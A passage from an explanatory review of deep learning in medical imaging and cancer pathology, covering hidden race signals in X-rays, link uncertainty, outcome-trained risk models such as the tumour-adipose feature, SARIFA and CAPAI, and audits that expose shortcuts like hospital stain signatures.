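| Chest X-rays with added noise | 0.74 to 0.80 |
| Blurred chest X-rays | 0.64 to 0.72 |
| Body mass index alone, without an image | 0.55 |
| Diagnoses alone, without an image | 0.52 to 0.61 |
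| Age, sex, disease and body build together, without an image | 0.64 to 0.65 |

Gichoya and colleagues then tried to find the pattern by removing information from the images. A high-pass filter removes broad shapes and keeps fine texture. The models still did well on images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays. A low-pass filter does the opposite, and it lowered performance substantially only when the images were badly degraded. Shrinking the images to 160 by 160 pixels left the AUC above 0.95, and even at 4 by 4 pixels the models did better than chance. In most cases, the models did almost as well with one ninth of the image as with the whole. When the researchers covered the areas highlighted by heat maps, the AUC fell but stayed at 0.67 or more. Clipping the brightest pixels to remove information about bone density made little difference.

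They could not identify any feature that explained the result. Disease may explain part of it, since a model trained on a set with an equal distribution of diseases reached an AUC of only 0.75. They also cite an earlier study of 1,296 chest X-rays in which the AUC for race was only 0.66, and suggest that its model's pretraining may explain the difference.

The finding does not extend to every kind of image. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* describes networks trained on ultrasound videos of the heart. The networks predicted age and sex accurately at other institutions, but their predictions of race were less accurate, did not carry over well, and seemed to depend on other characteristics that differ between racial groups in large sets of patients.

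Gichoya and colleagues trained their models to predict race, so their experiments show that information about race is present in the images and easy to learn, but not that a model trained to find disease uses it. A radiologist could not settle that question by looking at the images. The same difficulty arises in pathology, where networks can detect demographic signals in cancer slides.

Some patterns that doctors cannot see may be medically useful. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* cites networks that predict smoking status and blood pressure from photographs of the retina, and others that use knee X-rays to predict how much pain patients feel. Barzilay told Undark that current models capture patterns too subtle for the human eye, and asked whether patients should go without the benefit because human vision is limited.

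Researchers can check for a signal they suspect if they have a separate record of it. Gichoya and colleagues could study race because the patients had reported their own, and they recommend that imaging datasets include self-reported race where possible. Researchers can't check this way for a characteristic that no one has thought to record.

Computer scientists use the name "Clever Hans" for networks that rely on shortcuts, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's unconscious movements. Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, describes a harder case, the "Actually Smart Hans Problem", in which the features a network uses hold up on new data but no human being has a concept for them.

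Boge argues that networks have "functional concept proxies" instead of concepts. These are parts of a network that serve some of the functions a concept serves for a person, but fail in circumstances where the concept would not. A pathologist who has the concept of a fused gland can combine it with other concepts, revise it after new experience and explain it to a student. A network may sort fused glands from separate ones just as well, but it probably could not convey the criterion it uses. The race study is an intermediate case, because people have the concept of race but no concept for the visual pattern that goes with it. To remove this obstacle, researchers would have to isolate the pattern and form a new concept for it.

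### No answer to compare with on the day

A pathologist can check a model's Gleason grade by grading the same biopsy that afternoon. There is no equivalent check for a model trained on patient outcomes. For example, Barzilay and the radiologist Constance Lehman built a model that uses a mammogram to estimate a woman's risk of developing breast cancer within five years. A doctor who doubts a score can compare it with other risk estimates, but must wait up to five years to see whether the woman develops cancer. For cancers that return late, the wait can be ten years or more.

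One patient's outcome is weak evidence of whether a risk estimate was accurate, because a woman with a 20% risk may or may not develop cancer. If 100 women each have a true risk of 20%, the number who develop it will usually fall between 12 and 28, so a hospital needs many patients to tell a good estimate from a mediocre one. Treatment can also make an accurate model appear to have exaggerated the risk, if doctors treat high-risk patients more intensively and fewer of them relapse as a result.

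Researchers can avoid most of the wait by using old images from patients whose outcomes they already know. In 2019, Lehman and Barzilay reported such a study of mammograms from about 40,000 women. The model did substantially better than the standard method on a test set of about 4,000 of these women. But old images come from older machines, and the patients received older treatments.

An outcome in a medical record may also reflect what doctors did. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan discusses Deep Patient, a model that predicts many future illnesses from hospital records. It was unexpectedly poor at predicting uncomplicated diabetes. Its developers suspected this was because doctors often screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so how often patients were tested did not help identify who would develop it. Sullivan infers that the model partly tracks doctors' decisions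 to order tests. A prediction of "cancer found within five years" has the same weakness if some women have more scans than others.

### Secrecy, and too little time and training

A hospital may buy a model that predicts recurrence risk and receive only the scores from the company. Its doctors cannot see the model's weights, though they would learn little from them anyway. More importantly, they may not know which hospitals supplied the training slides, which outcome served as the label, or how the company chose the cut-off for "high risk". In the earlier example of the misleading stain, a doctor who learned that one laboratory had prepared most of the high-risk slides might have become suspicious.

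Secrecy about a model is the only one of these obstacles that people can decide to end. A hospital can require disclosure as a condition of purchase, or a regulator can examine the details in confidence. Lack of access to data can also prevent checking. Gichoya and colleagues could not investigate the study that conflicted with theirs because they had no access to its X-rays.

Published details do not help a doctor who lacks the time to read them or the statistical knowledge to judge them. Kohane told Undark that medicine already relies on practices based on publications that few doctors read in detail. Goldenberg said that doctors instead try some of their own cases on the system and decide from the results whether to trust it. This can expose a gross failure. The model that relied on the stain was right only half the time at other hospitals, so it would get about ten of 20 cases with known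 outcomes wrong. Rarer errors are easy to miss. If a model is wrong in 5% of cases, a doctor who tries 20 at random has a 36% chance of seeing no error. With 100 cases the chance falls below 1%, but few doctors would have time to assemble that many between appointments. A hospital could instead give a trained team time to test the model for all its doctors.

### Link uncertainty

Sullivan argues that the main obstacle to learning about the world from a model is "link uncertainty" rather than opacity. Link uncertainty is a lack of scientific evidence for the connection between the model and the thing it is supposed to be about. She supports her argument by comparing three deep networks that are about equally opaque.

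One model classifies photographs of moles as melanoma or harmless. Dermatologists have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer, so the link uncertainty is low. It is higher for Deep Patient, because nobody knows why many of the patterns in the records are associated with later disease. In the third case, researchers trained a network on photographs from dating websites to identify people's sexual orientation. With five photographs of each person, it reached an AUC of 0.91 for men and 0.83 for women. The researchers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth affect both orientation and the shape of the face. But the network also responded to grooming and to the conventions of profile pictures, which have nothing to do with hormones before birth. The link uncertainty was therefore very high, even though the network was accurate.

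Sullivan's view suggests that doctors in cancer medicine could learn more from outside evidence than from a network's code. Decades of research connect gland patterns with the course of prostate cancer, so a network that grades those patterns starts with a better-supported link to the disease than one that derives a new risk group from whole slides. Sullivan suggests strengthening a weak link through further statistical models, long-term studies of patients and clinical trials. *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* (Jensen, 2025) describes her view as commonly echoed.

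The argument still requires some knowledge of the model. Suppose dermatologists tend to put a ruler beside moles that worry them, and a network learns to respond to rulers. The evidence about the appearance of moles would be just as good, but it would not apply to this network. Sullivan accepts that people need to know in broad terms what a model responds to, and thinks heat maps can help rule out obvious proxies. In later work, Sullivan puts less weight on a model's inner details than on the higher-level features it relies on. Link uncertainty therefore changes what a doctor needs to find out, but the mixed units and invisible patterns can still make that information hard to get.

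Sullivan is also asking what scientists can understand by using a model. A doctor may only want to decide whether to act on a score. Whether the model's opacity should rule out acting on it is a separate question.

### A pathologist who cannot say how

A pathologist whose Gleason grades have matched patients' outcomes for 20 years might be able to say only that a difficult biopsy is pattern 4 because it looks like pattern 4. Most hospitals would be glad to employ her, so it may seem unfair to demand a fuller explanation from a network.

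Deep learning models are often compared to people who cannot explain their own skills. KMWorld's *Deep learning and ignorance* quotes the publisher Tim O'Reilly, who replied to worries about inscrutable models that he does not know how he catches a ball either. Philosophers call such unstated skill tacit knowledge. Crooked Timber (2026), an academic blog, argues that human minds are often opaque to one another in Humphreys' sense, and sometimes to themselves. By that definition, the pathologist's judgement is opaque. Any reason she gave might be one she made up afterwards. In both cases, an employer's best evidence is a record of results.

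A pathologist shares concepts with her colleagues. One of them can point to a gland and ask whether she considers it fused or merely cut at an angle, and she can answer even if she cannot state her whole rule. This is how Egevad and colleagues could sort experts' disagreements by cause. Her colleagues can also ask questions that nobody prepared for, such as whether the slide is too poorly stained to grade. An ordinary grading network would grade even that slide, unless its developers had built in a way to decline.

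Pathologists are likely to make familiar kinds of mistakes. Colleagues know that pathologists get tired and that some grade more severely than others, so they can arrange second opinions where errors are likely. They have much less experience of how neural networks fail, and no pathologist would think to look for the invisible alterations in an adversarial example.

Tacit skill is a modest standard, though, because grading varied widely between pathologists in a single Dutch laboratory. A network is also easier to experiment on than a pathologist. Researchers can run it on a thousand altered copies of one slide, changing the stain in some and hiding the glands in others, without fatigue or memory of earlier answers affecting its scores. These experiments can show which changes affect a score even when nobody can name the pattern behind it.

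## Cohort studies in which models found their own criteria

Researchers who train models on patient outcomes usually work with retrospective cohorts. They run the model on slides from a hospital's archive and compare its scores with the patients' recorded outcomes. In a few of these studies, researchers also tried to identify the features the model had learned. Pathologists can now score one of these features with an ordinary microscope.

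### Prostate cancer slides without annotations

In *Automated acquisition of explainable knowledge from unannotated histopathology images* (2019), Yamamoto, Tsuzuki and colleagues looked for patterns that predict whether prostate cancer will return after surgery. They used slides from 842 men who had their prostates removed at a Tokyo hospital, and counted a cancer as recurring when the man's PSA rose above 0.2 nanograms per millilitre. That happened within a year in 79 of the men. No pathologist outlined the tumours or checked that the slides used to build the features contained any cancer.

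The team built its features from the slides of 100 men, one slide each, and kept the other 742 men for testing. Software divided each slide into about 8,770 patches at low magnification. An autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a list of numbers and learns to rebuild the image from them, turned each patch into 2,048 numbers. K-means then sorted the patches into 100 clusters, which became the features. Each cluster received an impact score:

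impact score = r₊ / (r₊ + r₋)

Here r₊ is the cluster's share of all patches from men whose cancer soon returned, and r₋ is its share of all patches from the other men. A cluster that makes up 3% of the patches in the first group and 1% in the second scores 0.75.

Pathologists study the arrangement of glands at low magnification and the nuclei at high magnification. To imitate this, Yamamoto and colleagues had a second autoencoder process the same tissue at eight times the magnification, which gave each patch another score. They discarded any patch that scored above 0.5 at one magnification and below 0.5 at the other. This left 100 counts for each slide, one per cluster. They then used three standard statistical methods to predict recurrence from each patient's average counts.

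The table gives the AUCs with their 95% confidence intervals. The one-year figures come from whichever of the three methods did best.

| Test | Learned features | Gleason score | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrence within 1 year, 742 men | 0.820 (0.766–0.873) | 0.744 (0.672–0.816) | 0.842 (0.788–0.896) |
| Recurrence within 5 years, same men | 0.721 (0.672–0.769) | 0.695 (0.639–0.750) | 0.758 (0.710–0.806) |
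| Recurrence within 1 year, 95 men at two other hospitals | 0.845 (0.761–0.928) | 0.721 (0.552–0.889) | 0.884 (0.782–0.985) |

The learned features had a higher AUC than the Gleason score in every row, but the intervals overlap each time, and at five years the gap is only 0.026. The overlap does not rule out a difference. Both criteria ranked the same men, so a paired test could detect a smaller gap than the separate intervals suggest, but Yamamoto and colleagues do not report one. They conclude that the results from the other hospitals rule out overfitting, which is too strong a claim for 95 patients. The AUC would have fallen at those hospitals if the features had depended on one laboratory's stain, so it is encouraging that it did not. The team scanned all the slides on the same type of scanner, so these results cannot show whether the features depend on the scanner.

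The study also compared the learned features with the Gleason score alone, which is an easier test than the one a doctor would care about. Doctors know the PSA level and whether cancer reached the cut edge of the removed tissue (the surgical margin). Average PSA before surgery was 24.5 in men whose cancer returned within a year, compared with 11.7 in the others.

The pathologist Toyonori Tsuzuki examined the patches nearest the centre of each leading cluster. Of the ten clusters that pointed most strongly to recurrence, eight showed cancer of Gleason pattern 4 or 5, one showed dense stroma without cancer, and one showed bleeding. Of the ten that pointed away from recurrence, eight showed loose stroma without cancer, one showed cancer of pattern 3, and one showed cancer-free tissue from the surgical margin.

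The procedure had therefore largely rediscovered Gleason's patterns without being given them. None of the high-grade cancer in these patches had severely abnormal nuclei, which fits Gleason's decision to grade by growth pattern instead of the look of individual cells. Pathologists also already knew about the margin tissue, and Yamamoto and colleagues suggest that it may explain why combining the two criteria worked best. The stroma outside the tumour is the main candidate for a discovery, because pathologists do not normally assess it in the prostate. However, the explanation may simply be that a slide with a lot of normal stroma contains less cancer.

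No independent pathologist read the clusters. Tsuzuki was the paper's second author and had confirmed the Gleason scores at the main hospital. The features depended on recurrence data as well as the images. The autoencoders and k-means had no labels, but the researchers used recurrence to choose the 100 men, decide which patches to discard, and give extra weight to the clusters most closely tied to the outcome. They got almost the same accuracy with 10, 50 and 200 clusters, so the 100 clusters are a convenient way to divide the tissue rather than 100 naturally distinct types.

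### Tumour cells beside fat in bowel cancer

*Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning* (Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues, 2021) went further in measuring how much of a model's score people could account for. It applied the random-patch method of the team's 2020 study to stage II and III bowel cancer. Chemotherapy after surgery is standard in stage III, when the cancer has reached the lymph nodes. Only a minority of stage II patients benefit from it, and doctors struggle to tell which ones.

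The slides came from an archive in Graz, Austria. The team developed the model on 3,652 patients from 1984 to 2007, then tested it on 1,239 others from the same years and 738 from 2008 to 2013. One network located the tumour. A second, trained with the Cox loss on patches from in and around the tumour, gave each patient a risk score. The AUC for predicting death from the cancer within five years was 0.70 in the 1984 to 2007 test group and 0.69 in the 2008 to 2013 group. These values are modest, but the score separated patients whom staging groups together. Among stage II patients from 2008 to 2013, 86% of the low-risk group had not died of their cancer after five years, compared with 57% of the high-risk group.

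The researchers then tried to predict the model's score from features that people can name. They measured success by the share of variance explained, which is 100% if the features account for every difference between patients' scores and 0% if they account for none. Nine clinical features, including age, grade and the T and N categories, explained only 18%, so the score was evidently not just a restatement of the pathology report.

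To describe what that was, they used a separate network trained on everyday photographs to judge whether two images look alike. It produced embeddings for 100,000 tumour patches, and k-means grouped these into 200 clusters. The share of each patient's tumour that fell into each cluster explained 73% of the variance in the older group and 80% in the newer one. Ten of the clusters alone explained 57% and 61%, respectively.

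These percentages show how well the features explain the model's score, not patients' survival, so they could reach 100% even if the score were useless for predicting survival. The clusters also came from a different network. A cluster associated with high scores is a good clue to what the risk model responds to, but the model may be responding to something else that tends to appear in the same patches.

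The cluster most strongly linked to high scores showed small groups of moderately to very abnormal tumour cells beside fat, and the team named it the tumour-adipose feature. Its patches had an average risk score of 2.76, compared with 0.97 for the next-highest cluster. Patches in which pathologists had marked cancer invading lymph or blood vessels, a well-known sign of poor prognosis, averaged 1.03. The amount of the tumour-adipose feature alone predicted death from the cancer with an AUC of 0.661 in the older group, below the full model's 0.698. In the newer group, it nearly matched the model (0.682 against 0.686).

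A bowel tumour commonly meets fat after growing through the muscle of the bowel wall, which also makes it T3. The model might therefore have relearned the T category. Wulczyn and colleagues checked this in T3 patients alone, and both the model's score and the tumour-adipose feature still predicted survival. They suggested other explanations, such as obesity, an effect of fat cells on the cancer, or an irregular tumour edge, but did not test them.

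Another of the ten leading clusters is a reason for caution because it combined blur with a tissue pattern. The pathologists who reviewed it described out-of-focus regions, mostly of low-grade tumour. Patients with more of this cluster had lower risk scores, although the link was no longer statistically significant in the newer group (p = 0.187). Blur comes from preparing or scanning a slide and is unrelated to the patient's prognosis. The low-grade tumour may account for the lower scores, but the regression cannot show whether the model used the tumour pattern or the blur.

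The team also tested whether people could recognise the tumour-adipose feature. Five of the researchers studied 50 examples, practised on 50 more patches with feedback, and then judged 200 new ones. They agreed with the clustering algorithm on 87% to 95.5% of patches. The two anatomic pathologists scored slightly lower than the other three, so recognising the feature does not seem to require long training in pathology.

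### Scoring the feature by eye

*Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification* (L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues, 2023) tested the feature without the model. Two pathologists in Monza, Italy, studied the published patches and practised together on local cases. Without knowing the outcomes, they then independently examined every glass tumour slide from 258 patients with stage II or III colon cancer under ordinary microscopes. They put each patient into one of four categories and settled disagreements afterwards.

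| Tumour-adipose feature | Patients | Hazard ratio for death from any cause, adjusted for stage |
|---|---|---|
| None seen | 138 | 1 (reference) |
| In one place | 26 | 0.91 (0.46–1.78) |
| In several places | 31 | 1.00 (0.55–1.84) |
| Widespread | 63 | 1.87 (1.23–2.85) |

In the main planned analysis, L'Imperio and colleagues compared the bottom two rows with the top two and found a hazard ratio of 1.55 (1.07–2.25). For death from bowel cancer the ratio was 1.86, but the interval ran from 0.95 to 3.62, so chance could explain it. That comparison had little data because only 36 of the 123 deaths were counted as deaths from the cancer. L'Imperio and colleagues say the association depends on quantity. The pattern in the table looks more like a threshold, with all of the extra risk in the widespread category, although the two middle groups are small.

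In 90% of patients, the pathologists agreed on whether the feature was widespread (kappa 0.69). They agreed on the exact category, out of four, in 72%. The kappa is about what specialists reach with Gleason scores, and well above the 0.23 to 0.28 that L'Imperio and colleagues cite for judging vessel invasion on ordinary stained slides. However, the two pathologists were colleagues who had trained together, so they were likely to agree more often than strangers would, and the study covers a single hospital. Google, whose researchers had built the original model, partly funded the work.

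L'Imperio and colleagues call this the first validation of human experts learning from machine learning in pathology. A pathologist can now look for the feature without the network and debate with a colleague whether a particular patch qualifies. Pathologists can therefore check this one learned feature, but not the risk score as a whole. A patient can have a high score without any tumour cells near fat, and the pathologist would not know why the score was high.

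### A feature that pathologists had already found

Pathologists in Augsburg, Germany, had described nearly the same pattern without a model. They called it SARIFA, for "Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Areas", and published their first study of it in colon cancer in 2021. A tumour is SARIFA-positive if, in at least one spot on its advancing edge, a tumour gland or a group of five tumour cells directly touches fat cells, with no inflammation or scar-like stroma in between.

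Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues (2024) worked with members of both groups to compare the two features in *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker*. They reviewed 175 published patches that the clustering algorithm had assigned to the tumour-adipose feature, and 66.9% met the definition of SARIFA. All 25 of the most typical patches met it, and none of 125 patches from outside the cluster did.

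In some of the mismatched patches, a band of stroma or a pool of mucus separated the tumour from the fat. In others, there were no tumour cells near the fat, only inflammatory cells or small clusters of nerve cells that resembled tumour cells. The algorithm had grouped patches by overall appearance, so its feature had no sharp boundary and included some look-alikes. The pathologists' definition is narrower and specifies what would count as a counterexample.

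The narrower definition may also be better. Among 138 bowel cancers from a public American collection that had no direct contact between tumour and fat, 45 still had the tumour-adipose feature. Reitsam and colleagues found no significant difference in survival between these 45 patients and the rest, which suggests that direct contact matters more than closeness. The evidence is weak, because a comparison of this size could miss a moderate effect, and overall survival was somewhat shorter in the 45 (p = 0.22).

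SARIFA itself now has considerable support. Reitsam, Märkl and colleagues (2026), in *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)*, combined the published cohorts. In seven cohorts with 5,932 patients, SARIFA-positive patients died of their cancer at 1.77 times the rate of SARIFA-negative patients (interval 1.55 to 2.01). For death from any cause, the ratio was 1.53 in five cohorts with 4,545 patients. The analysis of each cohort adjusted for other risk factors, though not always the same ones, and the results were consistent. Agreement between pathologists was also good, with kappas from 0.77 to 0.92.

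Every cohort in the meta-analysis was retrospective, and two of its four authors had helped to develop SARIFA. There were too few cohorts to test for publication bias, the tendency for favourable results to be published more often than unfavourable ones. These results support the tumour-adipose feature only indirectly, because about a third of its patches are not SARIFA. Still, people and a network separately found much the same sign, which makes it hard to dismiss as a quirk of one archive or one algorithm.

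### What a risk score encodes

Buckner suggested trusting a pattern more if many different models keep finding it. Several bowel cancer models have now found such a pattern involving fat. *Predicting lymph node metastasis from primary tumor histology and clinicopathologic factors* (Krogue, Azizi and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that predicted from the main tumour whether cancer had reached the lymph nodes. When each learned feature was considered alone, the one most strongly linked to spread was fat with inflammatory cells and an occasional tumour cell. The evidence is only partly independent, because several of the same researchers had trained the model on slides from the same Graz archive.

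Better evidence comes from a different model and other patients. *Deep learning-based H&E-derived risk scores in colorectal cancer* (Reitsam, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined an attention-based model's scores for more than 4,000 patients in Germany, Australia and the United States. H&E is the standard pink and purple stain. The model's developers had trained it on outcomes in one of the German cohorts, without giving it information about fat or any other feature.

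The researchers reviewed 160 tumours, the 20 with the highest and the 20 with the lowest scores in each of four cohorts. The high-scoring tumours were much more likely to be high-grade, to be SARIFA-positive, and to show heavy budding, in which single tumour cells or tiny groups break away at the tumour's edge. The low-scoring ones were mostly low-grade with little budding, and many were early cancers.

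In 349 patients with complete data, SARIFA-positive tumours had 8.44 times the odds of falling into the model's high-risk group (interval 4.46 to 17.2), after adjustment for T category and lymph nodes. Neither T category nor lymph nodes significantly predicted the risk group in the same analysis. The three features together explained 29.6% of the variance in the model's score. Budding and grade probably account for some of the remaining 70%, but that analysis did not include them. Established subtypes based on gene activity were not significantly associated with the score.

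The model's score is associated with contact between tumour and fat, along with much else, but the researchers did not alter any slides to see whether the score changed. Reitsam and colleagues cite another model in which the stroma and its fibroblasts seemed to matter more than fat.

### A colon cancer score without a named feature

Other researchers have taken a model trained on patient outcomes towards the clinic without first identifying what it detects. Combined Analysis of Pathology and Artificial Intelligence (CAPAI) is a risk classification for colon cancer. Its image component is DoMore-v1-CRC, which a company later sold as Histotype Px Colorectal. According to *Translational AI in whole-slide image cancer histopathology*, this model consists of ten networks, five working at ×10 magnification and five at ×40. The networks in each set of five differ in their random starting weights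 and in the patches they trained on. The model classifies the patient's outlook as "good" or "poor" if the two sets agree, and as "uncertain" if they disagree.

CAPAI combines this answer with the T and N categories and the number of lymph nodes examined. Among patients in the original study who had chemotherapy after surgery, the high-risk group died of their cancer at 10.71 times the rate of the low-risk group. Dutch researchers wanted to know how the classification would perform in patients who had surgery without chemotherapy.

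The ASCO Post's *Validation of Pathology-AI Integration Tool for Risk Stratification* reports interim results from 2025. The researchers found 453 patients in 65 hospitals with high-risk stage II or stage III colon cancer who were fit and under 70 but had received no chemotherapy.

| CAPAI group | Patients | Had not died of the cancer after 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 215 | 93.7% |
| Intermediate risk | 156 | 87.5% |
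| High risk | 82 | 60.4% |

The high-risk patients died of their cancer at 7.9 times the rate of the low-risk patients (interval 4.1 to 15.2). CAPAI separated patients much more clearly than the tumour-adipose feature did in Monza, but the comparison favours CAPAI because it includes staging and the ratio compares its highest-risk group with its lowest. The interim figures do not show how much the image component improved prediction beyond the T and N categories.

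A doctor can check the staging part of a CAPAI result against the pathology report. For the image part, the doctor sees only "good", "uncertain" or "poor". The "uncertain" category exposes cases in which the two sets of networks disagree, but it does not protect against a shortcut visible at both magnifications, because both sets could learn it and would then agree.

Many other outcome-trained models also give a score without naming a feature. *HIBRID* (2025) describes one trained on 1,766 patients with bowel cancer and tested on 1,404 others, in whom the high-risk group had a hazard ratio of 2.31. ArteraAI's prostate cancer test and Mirai, which estimates breast cancer risk from mammograms, are two more examples. A developer whose only aim is accuracy would keep the whole score. In the older Graz patients, reducing the model to its best-known feature would have lowered the AUC from 0.698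 to 0.661.

### Brain tumour classes from DNA methylation

Some brain tumour classes that computers helped to define are now in the official classification. The computers used measurements of DNA methylation instead of images, and the method was not deep learning. *Methylation Profiling in Diffuse Gliomas* explains that cells attach small chemical groups, called methyl groups, to their DNA, and that methylation in a gene's control region silences the gene. The overall pattern of methylation differs between kinds of tumour. *Practical implementation of DNA methylation and copy-number-based CNS tumor diagnostics*, a 2018 paper from Heidelberg, gives a likely reason. The pattern seems to combine marks from the cell in which the cancer began with changes acquired later, and it stays fairly stable as the disease progresses.

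*Methylation profiling in neuropathological tumors diagnosis* reports that researchers in Heidelberg trained a classifier on about 2,800 reference tumours, and that the collection has since grown by many thousands. The classifier is a random forest, a large set of decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the methylation measurements and then votes for a class. According to *From Data to Decision*, the researchers later tested the classifier prospectively on 1,104 tumours of the brain and spinal cord.

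The World Health Organization's 2021 classification of these tumours adopted classes based on methylation. *Gliomatosis cerebri in children* used a later version of the classifier, which gives each tumour a calibrated score and distinguishes 184 types, those in the WHO classification plus some new subclasses. The study assigned a tumour to a subclass only if it scored at least 0.6 or clearly grouped with that subclass on a map of similar tumours.

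No pathologist can follow a forest of decision trees through thousands of measurements, so the rule is not much easier to read than a neural network. The classes are easier to check, because another laboratory can measure the methylation again and compare the result with the tumour's mutations and its appearance under the microscope. There is also a biological explanation for why the methylation pattern should reflect the kind of tumour. In Sullivan's terms, the link uncertainty is low even though the classifier is opaque. Risk groups from slide models have less such outside support.

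### What archived cases cannot show

All the bowel and prostate cancer results above come from treated patients, and the treatment affected their outcomes. The Dutch CAPAI study avoided part of this problem by choosing patients who had no chemotherapy. But Arsela Prelaj, an oncologist who discussed the study at the conference where the team presented it, pointed out that doctors may have withheld chemotherapy from patients who seemed to be at low risk. If so, the good survival in the low-risk group partly reflects the doctors' judgement.

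Even a perfect prognosis would not settle who should have chemotherapy. Within three years, about 6 in 100 patients in the CAPAI low-risk group died of the cancer, compared with roughly 40 in 100 in the high-risk group. Low-risk patients therefore have little to gain from chemotherapy, but because nobody in the cohort had it, the study cannot show how many deaths it would have prevented in either group.

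The evidence on how to treat SARIFA-positive tumours is confusing. Reitsam and colleagues describe an analysis of gene activity which predicted that these tumours would resist oxaliplatin, a common drug for bowel cancer, and a Dutch cohort in which SARIFA-positive patients survived longer if they had received chemotherapy or other additional treatment after surgery, while SARIFA-negative patients gained little or nothing. A doctor could use the first finding to argue for avoiding oxaliplatin and the second to argue for treating more intensively. Neither finding is strong enough to act on, because the gene analysis relied on experiments with cell lines and the difference in benefit between the two groups of Dutch patients was not statistically significant.

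Archived cases can also contain unexplained differences between patients. In the American collection, Reitsam and colleagues found that the bowel cancer model put Black patients in its high-risk group more often than expected by chance (p = 0.015), although some of the groups were small. These patients may have had more advanced disease or worse access to care, or the model may have picked up something in the slides correlated with race. The association alone does not distinguish between these explanations.

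A model may even use a cue in the cohort that nobody can find afterwards. Staff in Graz had scanned most of the stage II slides before the stage III slides. When Krogue and colleagues began training their lymph node model, it did suspiciously well. They found that it gave higher probabilities of spread to slides scanned after a certain date, even when the patient's lymph nodes were free of cancer. The survival model of Wulczyn and colleagues used slides from the same archive, and a cue to the scan date could have helped it too, since stage III patients die of their cancer more often. That model could also separate patients within a single stage, which is some reassurance, because a cue that only distinguished the two stages would not help there.

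Krogue and colleagues checked the scanner settings, the data stored with each image and the notes from the scanning operation, and compared slides from before and after the date, but could not see any difference. They removed every slide scanned before that date from the training data and retrained the model. In patients at Stanford, adding the new learned features to clinical information raised the AUC from 0.716 to 0.740, but the confidence interval for the gain just included zero.

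## Audits that test which criterion a model uses

Krogue and colleagues noticed the scan-date cue in the Graz slides only because their model did suspiciously well. In an audit, researchers instead name a cue that a model might be using in place of the disease, such as a hospital's stain or a different mutation, and test whether the model's predictions depend on it. They have five main ways to do this.

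| Design | What a bad result looks like | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Test within subgroups where the suspected cue is constant | The AUC falls once the cue can no longer help | Cues that still vary within the subgroup |
| Test at hospitals that supplied no training data | The AUC or calibration gets worse | Cues that go with the label at every hospital |
| Try to recover the cue from the embedding | A simple classifier can read the cue from the numbers | Whether the model uses the cue |
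| Compare with a simple baseline, such as tumour grade | The model does little better than the baseline | Whether the model uses the same information as the baseline |
| Alter the cue in the image | The score changes although the tissue has not | Cues that nobody altered |

The last design gives the most direct evidence of what affects a score, because it is the only one that changes the suspected cue while keeping the patient the same. The other designs compare groups of patients or slides, which may differ in ways other than the cue.

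Some of the first known shortcuts were easy to see, such as the rulers and surgical ink beside suspicious moles, which networks learned to associate with melanoma. *Drop the shortcuts* mentions models for detecting COVID-19 that could rely on markers printed on chest X-rays. Developers can crop out a ruler but not a hospital's stain, which covers the whole slide.

### Hospital signatures in tumour slides

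The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA) is a public American collection of tumour slides and genetic data from many hospitals, and researchers have trained a large share of pathology models on it. In *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) trained networks to identify which hospital had supplied a slide, using slides from more than 3,000 TCGA patients with six types of cancer. The average AUC ranged from 0.964 to 0.998 depending on the cancer. A network given the patients' clinical characteristics instead of the slides averaged only 0.623, so differences between the hospitals' patients explain little of this success. Stain normalisation, which adjusts all the slides to a common colour standard, left the average AUC above 0.85 with every method they tried.

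A network that recognises the hospital can often predict the label too. Cancer stage differed between hospitals for all six cancers. Only two hospitals had supplied breast cancer data in which most patients' disease progressed within three years, so a network could predict progression fairly well by recognising those two.

Howard and colleagues measured how much this had inflated published results. In ordinary cross-validation, researchers divide patients into, say, three groups, train on two, test on the third, and rotate. Patients from one hospital end up in both the training and the test groups. Howard and colleagues instead kept all of a hospital's patients in the same group, and used an optimisation method to give each group a similar share of positive cases. They compared the two procedures on 58 characteristics of patients and tumours. The average AUC was 0.069 lower with the hospitals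 kept apart, and models could no longer predict 20 of the 56 characteristics they had predicted under the ordinary procedure.

| What the model predicted | AUC, hospitals mixed | AUC, hospitals kept apart |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic ancestry, in breast cancer | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| ALK fusion (a target for drugs), in lung adenocarcinoma | 0.637 | 0.417 |
| RNF43 mutation, in bowel cancer | 0.688 | 0.494 |
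| Survival without progression for 3 years, in squamous lung cancer | 0.589 | 0.485 |
| Mucinous type, in bowel cancer | 0.788 | 0.712 |

Predictions of characteristics with a clear basis in the tissue declined much less. Predictions of grade in head and neck cancer did not get worse, and predictions of the main tissue types of breast cancer hardly changed. Some of the genetic changes were rare, so chance may explain part of the decline in predicting them. Keeping hospitals apart can also lower a model's score unfairly, by removing a real biological association that exists at only one hospital.

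The same team tested the effect of stain directly by altering it. They took breast cancer slides from a single hospital, which removed most accidental differences in preparation, and trained models to pick out 23 target slides from 69. Across runs, they varied how many of the target tumours lacked the oestrogen receptor (ER), a real biological difference that is visible in the tissue, and how many of the target slides had an artificial stain change. When all 23 had the stain change, the AUC reached 1.00, and even the most effective colour correction lowered it only to 0.934. As more target slides had the stain change, increasing the biological difference no longer steadily improved the result. This suggests that a strong stain cue can keep a model from using a real one, as in the worked example of tissue and stain.

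The University of Chicago was the only hospital in the breast cancer collection where most patients had African ancestry. Models trained on other Chicago slides were more likely than models trained without them to misclassify patches from Chicago's patients of European ancestry as African. The test included only three such patients, but this is the error a model would make if it inferred ancestry from the hospital. UChicago Medicine's *Artificial intelligence models to analyze cancer images can take shortcuts* describes how such shortcuts could harm patients. If one hospital serves people with poor access to care, a model may learn to give a bad prognosis to any slide with that hospital's stain, whatever the tumour looks like.

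### Scanner and hospital traces in foundation models

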